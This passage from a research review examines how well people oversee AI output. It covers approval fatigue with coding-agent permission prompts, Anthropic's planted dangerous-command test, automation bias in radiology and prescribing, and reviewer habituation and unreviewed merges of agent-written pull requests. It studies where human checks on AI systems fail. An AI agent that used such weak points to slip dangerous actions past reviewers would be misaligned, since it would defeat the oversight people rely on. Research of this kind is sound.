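so better AI leaves more errors undetected only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the base rate shrinks. Here the miss rate grew about fourfold while the base rate fell to a fiftieth.

The gain can disappear if something else changes too. If a company responds to the better system by producing 12 times as much, the number of missed errors returns to about 35. The harm is also the same if each remaining error does 12 times as much damage, which could happen if the AI has stopped making simple mistakes but still makes serious ones. A company that removes other safeguards because its reviewers used to catch 93% of errors will be relying on reviewers who now catch 70%.

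The loss is clearest for errors that better AI doesn't make rarer, such as malicious code planted by an attacker. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 items are attacks both before and after the AI improves, and reviewers miss attacks as often as other errors. Reviewers then miss an average of 0.7 attacks when half of all items are bad, and three when the attacks are the only bad items left.

### Drift across a sequence of decisions

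Reviewers may also change their standards as they work through a list, whatever the base rate. The best-known evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on prisoners' requests, mostly for parole. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings was about 65% at the start of each session and fell to nearly zero by the end. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges, who then took the easier option of refusing.

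That conclusion holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, usually went last in a session. Danziger's team replied that the decline remained after they had adjusted for legal representation. But Glöckner (2016) notes in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they didn't report whether the decline became smaller.

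Glöckner also thought the effect was implausibly large. A fall from 65% to 5% is an effect size of 1.96, whereas a replication project in 23 laboratories had estimated the effect of mental depletion at 0.04. Glöckner then used a simulation to show that a judge who never tires could produce a similar curve. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. With five minutes left before a break, only 12% of the cases that would end in a favourable ruling could be finished in time, compared with 46% of the others. Since 36% of all requests succeed, about 13% of the cases that could be finished would be favourable. A judge who leaves long cases until after the break will therefore seem to become harsher just before it.

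This explanation works only if the judge has some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger's team reported that judges didn't see the details in advance. Without that foresight, the simulated drop was only about 15%, and it came partly from the original decision to discard the last 5% of the data. The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of how strongly fatigue affects decisions, though Glöckner's simulation doesn't prove that fatigue had no effect on the judges.

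*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger test. Nurses on a Swedish medical advice line rated how urgently each caller needed care, and callers reached them in close to random order. Before seeing the data, the researchers fixed their methods and predicted that tired nurses would give their usual rating more often and choose higher urgency to be safe.

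In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift took calls from the same pool of patients as nurses who had just started. The first group had worked for 6.5 hours on average and the second for just over half an hour. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. These tests used about 14,600 of the 231,076 calls, since few calls allowed a clean comparison. The tests measured whether ratings shifted, not whether the ratings were correct, so they could have missed random mistakes in both directions.

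In earlier data from the same service, the researchers did find a pattern that looked like fatigue when they compared times of day. But different patients call at different times, which may explain the pattern without any change in the nurses. A company that sees approvals rise in the afternoon should check whether the afternoon's work is different before it attributes the rise to tired reviewers.

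### Repeated approvals

AI agents that write code can also delete files or send data elsewhere, so some ask the user for permission before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of its coding agent, Claude Code, stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%.

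A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless, because most requests are probably safe. If 97% are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Reviewers of very different quality can also have the same approval rate. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer who rejects every dangerous request and 2% of the safe ones approves about 97% of all requests. So does a reviewer who rejects 3% of requests at random, but that reviewer also approves about 97% of the dangerous ones.

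Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task, so they evidently don't approve everything they see. But a user may reject a safe plan because another approach seems better, whereas a routine command leaves little to disagree with. The gap between 3% and 39% could therefore exist even if users read everything.

Measuring carelessness requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

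This is much better evidence of poor review than the approval rate, but it doesn't show that habituation during the session was the main cause. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, failed to understand the commands, or cared little about a test environment that wasn't theirs. They also saw only one dangerous request each, so the prevalence effect could have contributed. Anthropic doesn't report whether the late requests went to a random group of testers. If people who click quickly get through more requests, they would be overrepresented after the 50th request, and the drop in detection from 17% to 5% would partly reflect a change in the group of testers.

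Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission requests with its automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, many users had already given up on the requests. By its count, 62% had at some point turned them off or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with them off. (The section on code review describes a study of repeat reviewers on GitHub, where the work is closer to reading than to clicking.)

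### Why sending more to a reviewer can catch less

If attention declines with workload, a reviewer who checks everything can catch fewer errors than one who checks only part of it. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from a study. Of 1,000 items, 20 are bad, and software has ranked the items by risk. A reviewer who checks k items detects, on average, this share of the bad ones among them:

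the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.0008k

| Items reviewed | Bad items among them | Average detection | Bad items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 100 | 10 | 92% | 9.2 |
| Riskiest 300 | 16 | 76% | 12.2 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 20% | 4.0 |

Checking 300 items instead of 100 adds six bad ones and lowers the detection rate only slightly, so the reviewer catches more bad items in total. The other 700 items contain only four bad ones, and checking them too cuts the detection rate by almost three quarters.

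The result holds only if the extra work reduces attention to the riskiest items. That can happen if the reviewer sees the items in mixed order or hurries from the start because the pile is large. But a reviewer who checked the riskiest items first, at the usual pace, would have caught 12 bad ones by the 300th item, and continuing couldn't reduce that number. Fatigue that builds up during the review also can't explain all of the drop to 20%. The formula gives average detection of 50% over 625 items, so even if the reviewer caught nothing after that, the average over 1,000 would be 31%. In mixed order, that would be enough to catch about six bad items, half as many as from the riskiest 300.

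*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general method called FALCON. A program assigns each item to an AI system or a person, based on the item and how many the person has already judged. Each item the person judges can make them less accurate on every later one. The program learns to maximise overall accuracy while keeping the person's share of the work within set limits. It can save the person for hard cases, and give even those to the AI once the person is too tired to judge them better than the AI would.

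In tests on four image collections, including colon tissue and everyday photographs, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods that treat human accuracy as constant, whatever share of the images went to the AI. But the tests used simulated people, whose accuracy followed an assumed curve. In one example, it rose from 80% to 95% as they warmed up, then fell towards 50%. The simulated people were as likely to be wrong about an easy image as a hard one, and they didn't recover until the next session.

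The tests show how to divide the work if people tire in this way. The mammogram readers showed no such collapse over 200 cases, so a system that assumed one would have taken cases away from experts who were still reliable. Before using such a method, an organisation would need to measure how its reviewers' error detection changes with workload, for example by planting known errors at different points in their work.

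## Automation bias in reviewers

Reviewers often see a machine's assessment before forming their own. A radiologist may open a scan on which software has already marked a suspicious area, and a programmer may read an AI reviewer's comments before reading the code. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such an assessment instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

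Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice, for instance by rejecting a sound patch because the software flagged it as faulty. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the software didn't flag it.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes an experiment in which 120 medical students near the end of their degree prescribed drugs for nine invented cases, with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. On simple cases, students missed 38% fewer prescribing errors with correct alerts than with no alerts, and 33% more with incorrect alerts. About two thirds of the students accepted a false alert.

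Unlike fatigue and habituation, automation bias can lead a fresh reviewer to defer to a machine on the first item of the day. The direct way to measure it is to compare reviewers' decisions on the same items with and without the machine's verdict.

Automation bias is hard to distinguish from justified trust. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time and a system is right 95% of the time. If checking takes too much time, the reviewer does well to follow the system, even though this will cause some mistakes that the reviewer alone would have avoided. Accepting a wrong verdict is therefore not enough to show bias. Trust is excessive when the reviewer ignores visible evidence against the verdict or skips a check that would have been worth the time. Most experiments count only the wrong verdicts that people accept, so they show how easily a machine can mislead reviewers but not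 whether the reviewers were unreasonable to trust it.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that guides what doctors do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

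| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study. They resisted wrong AI suggestions better than the other readers, but still got more than half of those cases wrong.

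The gap between the two columns overstates the harm because it includes any benefit from correct suggestions, and nobody read the mammograms without suggestions to provide a baseline. If inexperienced readers would have been right 60% of the time alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but not how many errors a real system would cause.

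In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. Some of the markings pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. On the scans with these false markings, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI, but in only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

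In the wider literature, it is less clear that experience protects reviewers. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviews many such experiments, including 11 that compared how experts and novices acted on AI advice. Experts followed the advice less in four, and the other seven found no clear relationship between expertise and following it.

Automation bias may depend as much on the setting as on the person. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found automation bias used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In three others, experts did tasks that matched their real work, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. People paid per task have a good reason to accept a suggestion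 and move on.

### Missing what the machine did not flag

Errors of omission are harder to notice in practice because there is no bad suggestion to trace them back to. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking partly explains the drop. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI gave no warning, readers were less likely to look at the cancer and looked at it for less time.

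This was a small study with an unusually large share of AI errors. In practice, the loss has to be set against the cancers that readers find only because the AI flagged them. Suppose there are 100 cancers and the AI flags 90. If readers detect 71% of all cancers alone, they find 71. If they detect 85% of the flagged cancers and 39% of the rest, they find about 80. The team does better overall, yet it now misses six of the ten cancers that the AI overlooked, instead of three. (A later section covers screening trials in which AI decides how much of radiologists' time each case gets.)

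Automation bias is most dangerous when reviewers are there specifically to catch what the machine misses. With the figures above, 6.1% of cancers escape both the AI and the readers, because the readers' miss rate rises to 61% on the cancers the AI has missed. A manager who multiplied the AI's 10% miss rate by the readers' 29% would expect only 2.9% to escape both.

### Whether training helps

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

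The physicians who received advice with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians whose advice had no planted errors. This gap understates the effect of the errors because it includes the three cases without them. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the first group scored about 62% on the cases with errors, 23 points lower than the second group.

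The trial shows that planted errors could still mislead physicians who had taken the course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant took it. A useful test of any remedy would also measure how physicians respond to correct advice, because a warning that made them distrust all advice would protect them from the planted errors but also keep them from benefiting from good advice.

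### Whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine

This may not be automation bias, since wrong information from any source might have the same effect. A physician who read the same mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might have done just as badly. Qazi's trial can't settle this, because both groups received advice from an AI system.

Giving a third group the same wrong recommendations under a colleague's name could distinguish between the two accounts. If that group did better than the physicians who thought the advice came from AI, the machine's involvement would explain part of the harm. If it did equally badly, the harm would come from wrong advice in general. Another group with no advice would show how much of the 11.6-point gap came from bad advice doing harm and how much from good advice helping.

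*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the supposed source of advice affects how accurately physicians diagnose chest X-rays. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians each saw eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants thought it came from an AI system and the others thought it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate, and the supposed source made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI, but they weren't significantly better at resisting wrong advice.

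Gaube and colleagues also looked for physicians who were especially easy to mislead. Among the non-radiologists, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. Two cases are too few to show whether this reflects a lasting trait. The non-radiologists as a group were wrong on about 62% of such cases, so about 39% of them would have gotten both wrong by chance alone.

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found a similar result in a different task. They asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that supposedly came from either AI or humans and was wrong half the time. People agreed with the AI guidance on 48.4 of the 80 faces and with the human guidance on 46.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

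In a study by Pearson and colleagues, people agreed with guidance on 76% of faces when it was right and 43% when it was wrong. People without guidance were 67% accurate, so people who ignored the guidance would agree with 67% of the right verdicts and 33% of the wrong ones. The guidance therefore raised agreement by nine or ten points in both cases, which suggests that participants couldn't tell good guidance from bad. Overall accuracy stayed at 66% because the gains and losses cancelled out. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with it more often when it was right, but people who ignored it completely would also do that.

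One result suggested an effect specific to machines. People with more favourable attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones when they received AI guidance, but not when they received human guidance. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor, and sceptics caught more errors.

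The objection is probably right that much of what researchers call automation bias is ordinary deference to advice. It is still a problem for review because machines give advice differently. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at a case themselves, whereas software can offer a diagnosis before they start. Software can also give every reviewer the same wrong verdict. Two people who read a case independently make partly different mistakes, but if both start from the same suggestion, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

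### Whether explanations improve checking

A common proposal is for the AI to give reasons for its verdicts so that reviewers can find flaws in the reasoning. If the reasons help reviewers check, they should agree with the AI more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. If the reasons are merely persuasive, agreement should rise in both cases.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this in a real competition for ideas to improve health equity, run by the social enterprise platform MIT Solve. Seventy-two experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 entries to decide which should go on to the next round. They worked without AI, with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons. The criteria included questions of fact and questions of judgment.

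Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI's recommendation 12 percentage points more often when the AI gave reasons. On objective criteria, reasons made no significant difference. This suggests persuasion, because the reasons had the most influence where screeners had the fewest facts to check them against. The effects were similar for experts and other screeners.

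*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 3,002 decisions, reports that screeners with either kind of AI help made better decisions than those without it. Adding reasons to the AI's recommendations made screeners follow them more often but did not improve decisions any further. The reasons also seemed to lead screeners to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential. That would be a serious problem in a competition meant to find new ideas, although an idea's potential is hard to judge at this stage.

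When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on the recommendation were more likely to override it. This could mean that closer reading exposes mistakes, but it could equally mean that screeners who already disagreed looked for evidence to support their view.

Medical studies offer little more support for explanations:

- *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that physicians were most accurate when AI advice came with a mark on the image. But all of the advice was correct, so physicians who simply trusted the marks would also have done well.
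- Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 student and qualified radiographers a heatmap of where the AI had looked, followed by its diagnosis and percentage confidence. The feedback did not help when the AI was wrong, which it was on nine of the 21 examinations used.
- *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that explanations didn't significantly increase agreement beyond the effect of the suggestion itself. Some participants thought the factors listed in the explanations made no medical sense. It also describes an earlier experiment in which explanations failed to protect users from deliberately poor recommendations about psychiatric drugs.

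Sánchez suggests that advice helps most when the user can check it with little effort. A radiologist can look at a marked region of a scan in seconds, but checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the difference that Lane and colleagues found between objective and subjective criteria. It also suggests that an explanation should point to something the reviewer can inspect, such as a line of code or a passage in a source, since a longer argument only gives the reviewer more to check.

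### Effort and time pressure

If reviewers defer to AI more when they are busy, AI assistance will be least safe in overloaded teams, which need it most. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) tested whether time pressure increases deference. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI model. In both rounds, the experts were limited to ten seconds per image for half of the images.

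The researchers measured how far each expert moved towards the AI:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would have a reliance score of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it. Relying more on the AI was partly sensible, because the experts' own estimates were worse under time pressure. With the time limit, their average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without AI, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it.

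Time pressure did not change how often the AI misled the experts. Some genetic tests require at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted the cases in which an expert was on the correct side of that threshold without AI but moved to the wrong side when shown a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) both with and without the time limit. The rate would be higher among only the cases where the AI could have misled someone, since the 280 estimates include many where the AI was right. Some experts might also have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without AI, but the study had no control group to test this.

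Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure made these mistakes more severe, citing a rise in average error from 19.4 to 27.8 points. But the difference could easily be due to chance, because each condition had only 19 mistakes and they varied widely. The researchers acknowledge that a countdown may not resemble the pressure of a large caseload.

The prescribing experiment found no sign that interruptions or complexity increased automation bias. Students accepted false alerts in 66% of simple cases, 54% of simple cases with interruptions and 52% of complex cases. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and others in which it reduced it. The evidence supports a modest increase in reliance on automation when time is short, but not a general rule that workload makes automation bias more common.

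The effort needed to disagree may be easier to control. Beck and colleagues had some participants only flag wrong suggestions, while others also had to supply the right figure. Those who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. In many review systems, disagreeing also takes more effort, because approving takes one click while rejecting requires a written reason. Letting reviewers flag an item now and explain later would reduce this imbalance, although someone would still have to do the extra work.

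### When overriding the machine makes things worse

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Suppose it gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right with probability a. The reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong verdicts but also overturns a share o of its right ones. The reviewer improves accuracy only if

c(1 − a) > o × a

The table assumes 1,000 items and a reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong verdicts and overturns 10% of right ones.

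| System's accuracy alone | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Accuracy with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 80 | 84.0% |
| 95% | 30 | 95 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 6 | 99 | 89.7% |

This reviewer improves accuracy as long as the system is right less than about 86% of the time. Above that, an equally skilled reviewer lowers it, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right verdicts to overturn. If the system is 99% accurate, a reviewer who corrects 60% of its errors improves accuracy only by overturning less than about 0.6% of its right verdicts.

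Real reviewers do overturn correct verdicts. In Dratsch's experiment, all three groups miscategorized about a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was correct. If the reported percentages apply to the 40 test cases, inexperienced readers categorized about 62% of them correctly and very experienced readers about 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70%. The inexperienced readers accepted too many wrong suggestions and also rejected too many correct ones. Pearson and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which people using a simulated recognition system made both kinds of error and did worse than the system alone.

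A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, may be another example. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't measure which.

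Accuracy is not always the right standard. Blocking 95 harmless posts to stop 30 dangerous ones could be worthwhile. A reviewer may also know something the system doesn't, such as a patient's wishes or a planned change elsewhere in the code. Overrides that draw on such knowledge are more likely to be right than those that come from a second look at the same information.

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers improve on the system by later checking a sample of their overrides. It can leave out the items where they agreed with the system, because review didn't change those verdicts. To measure automation bias, however, it also needs to sample the agreements, since they include all the wrong verdicts that reviewers accepted.

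## Code review

A pull request is a proposed change to the code in a team's shared repository. It contains a description and the lines the author wants to add or remove. Automated tests usually run on the new code. A reviewer can leave inline comments on particular lines, then approve the change, request changes, or comment without doing either. Someone with permission merges the change or closes the request. In many projects, authors can merge their own work without waiting for anyone.

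*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists several purposes of review besides catching defects: passing on knowledge, training newcomers, keeping the team aware of changes, and governance. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has still learned how the new code works, which helps if it breaks later.

Most research on review predates AI. Formal inspections, in which a group went through code together, date back about five decades. By 2013, researchers were describing a much lighter practice, with few reviewers, brief discussions and quick approvals. Agarwal and colleagues' summary of the older findings reports that projects where more people took part in reviews tended to have better code later, and that reviewers' workload and the defects they found depended on how large a change was, how many files it touched and how the author presented it. These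 findings come from people reviewing code that other people wrote at human speed.

### Repeat reviewers of agents' code

Coding agents edit files, run tests and open pull requests themselves. Much of the research on how people review this work uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 agent-written pull requests from GitHub. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 from more popular repositories. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of these, according to the counts in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

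In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AIDev to test whether people become less strict as they review more agent-written code. They studied 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. They ordered the reviews by each reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths.

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
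|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals made up 28% of the reviews, and most of the rest were comments without a verdict, not rejections. The researchers also split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. From the early half to the late half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

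Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust. They may have built up a backlog and cleared it by approving. Or they may have become habituated, approving by reflex and looking less closely. The researchers favour habituation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose, and fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. They argue that reviewers who had gained well-founded trust would have approved more but inspected the code just as carefully.

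That argument is weak, because inline comments show how many problems a reviewer raised, not how hard the reviewer looked. Someone who approves a change usually has little to write. Suppose approving reviews had no inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4. The rise in approvals alone would then cut the average from 1.01 to 0.81, which is almost the whole decline. Well-founded trust can also justify a quicker look, since in the queueing model described earlier, a reviewer who correctly judges a draft to be safer should spend less time on it.

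The longer delays don't settle the question either, because they include the time a pull request waited before anyone opened it, and GitHub doesn't record how long a reviewer spent reading. Yu and colleagues think pull requests waited longer but reviewers spent less time on them. That fits the data, but the part about reading time is a guess.

The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, so reviewers weren't just seeing smaller changes. Reviewers also didn't become more lenient towards everyone. In January 2025, they approved agents' changes less often than human-written ones from the same repositories (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, they approved agents' changes more often than human-written ones, by about ten percentage points. This comparison is somewhat imprecise because the human sample of 6,618 pull requests appears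 to be the one from which another team later removed 1,044 made by bots or AI agents.

In a further test, approval correlated more closely with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date. If the agents had improved through updates, approval should have depended more on the date. But a reviewer's experience also grows over time, and the median reviewer did only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate.

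Reviewers may also have learned to use the agents better, which would fit the results as well as habituation does. With GitHub's Copilot, which showed the clearest rise in approval, a maintainer assigns a task to the agent and the agent opens a pull request. A maintainer who has done this thirty times probably chooses more suitable tasks and describes them more clearly. The agent's code would then deserve more approvals and fewer comments as the maintainer gained experience, with no similar change in code written by people.

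Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved. Their study is good evidence that people approve more of an agent's work as they review more of it, but it doesn't show that they miss more defects. Testing that would require planting known defects early and late in a reviewer's experience, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, or checking whether later approved changes needed more repairs than earlier ones.

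### How much code merges without review

The reported share of code that goes unreviewed ranges from 12% to more than 60%, mostly because researchers count different things. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in AIDev, merged or not. AI alone reviewed another 22.7%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

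These numbers reflect the repositories as much as the agents. When Duma and colleagues looked only at repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests in the data, 28.9% of the agent-written ones had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of the human-written ones. People took part in reviewing about 30% of all pull requests in each group. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

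*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) measured what share of merged changes received no comments or reviews from anyone other than the author. It was 79.0% when a person opened the pull request after working with an agent, under 2% (83 of 4,751) when an agent opened it from its own account, and 19.8% when people made the change without an agent.

The difference between 79% and 2% partly reflects how authorship and review are recorded. When a developer opens a pull request for a change Codex wrote, the developer counts as the author, and their reading of the code isn't recorded. If Copilot opens the same pull request, the developer's comments count as outside review. A developer who checks an agent's code before submitting it may have reviewed it well, but nobody else has looked at it.

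Agarwal and colleagues followed the trend in 2,860 repositories until February 2026, using data collected separately from AIDev. The table compares the three studies.

| Study | What it counted | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | No recorded review, merged or not, in the same repositories | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged without feedback from anyone but the author | 64% | 19.8% |
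| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged without human review, February 2026 | about 12% | about 14% |

In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written changes in those repositories had no human review, and the share has since fallen to 12%. The fall suggests that many projects tried merging agents' work without review and then stopped. Projects also seem to have chosen which changes to leave unreviewed. Among those that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes.

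Agarwal and colleagues present this as the opposite of habituation, but both findings can be true. A project can start reviewing every agent-written change while each reviewer becomes easier to satisfy. More review also didn't always involve a second person. In the average project, the author was the only human involved in 40.1% of merged agent-written changes, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones.

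Human-written code also often merges without anyone else's approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests from agents and people in five repositories. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Nearly all the approved pull requests in both groups merged. Without approval, 61% of the people's pull requests still merged, usually because people merged their own, compared with 12% of the agents'. The main difference in those projects was that people had permission to merge.

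Comparing human-written code with agent-written code depends on knowing who wrote it. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines files that configure servers and networks, and finds that agent-written pull requests with no disclosure outnumber disclosed ones by more than two to one. Overall, 87.4% of the undisclosed pull requests were merged, against 78.9% of human-written ones. But when compared within the same repository and adjusted for size and other factors, the undisclosed ones were merged four percentage points less often. Studies that rely on disclosure labels would count many undisclosed changes as human, which would make human and agent code look more alike than they are.

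### Defects after merging

Review matters because of what happens to the code afterwards, but there is much less evidence on this. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) measured how often a merged change needed a repair within 30 days. They looked for later bug fixes that edited at least one of the same files, then used an AI judge to decide whether each fix repaired the earlier change. One of the researchers checked a sample of the repairs the judge had identified and found that 90% were identified correctly.

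Over the same period, 3.68% of agent-written changes and 2.34% of human-written ones needed a repair. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote about 70% of the repairs, and people wrote 27%.

The difference is 13 extra repairs per 1,000 changes, which is small compared with the growth in volume. At these rates, a team that went from 1,000 human-written changes to 3,000 agent-written ones would go from 23 repairs to 110. About 40 of the extra 87 would come from the higher repair rate, and the rest from merging three times as many changes.

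Repairs are an imperfect measure of defects. They include only faults that somebody noticed within a month, so they would miss a security hole that nobody found. Developers can also now ask an agent to immediately fix a minor fault that they would once have left alone or corrected as part of a later change, which would raise the repair rate even if there were no more faults. However, if the human sample included undisclosed work by agents, the gap would have looked smaller than it was.

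It was also hard to tell in advance which agent-written changes would need repair, because they looked almost the same as the others on four measures available at merging. Within the same repository, however, a pull request with ten times as many commits (separately saved sets of edits) as another had about six times the odds of needing repair. Commit counts could help reviewers decide where to look, although a large change also has more places for a fault.

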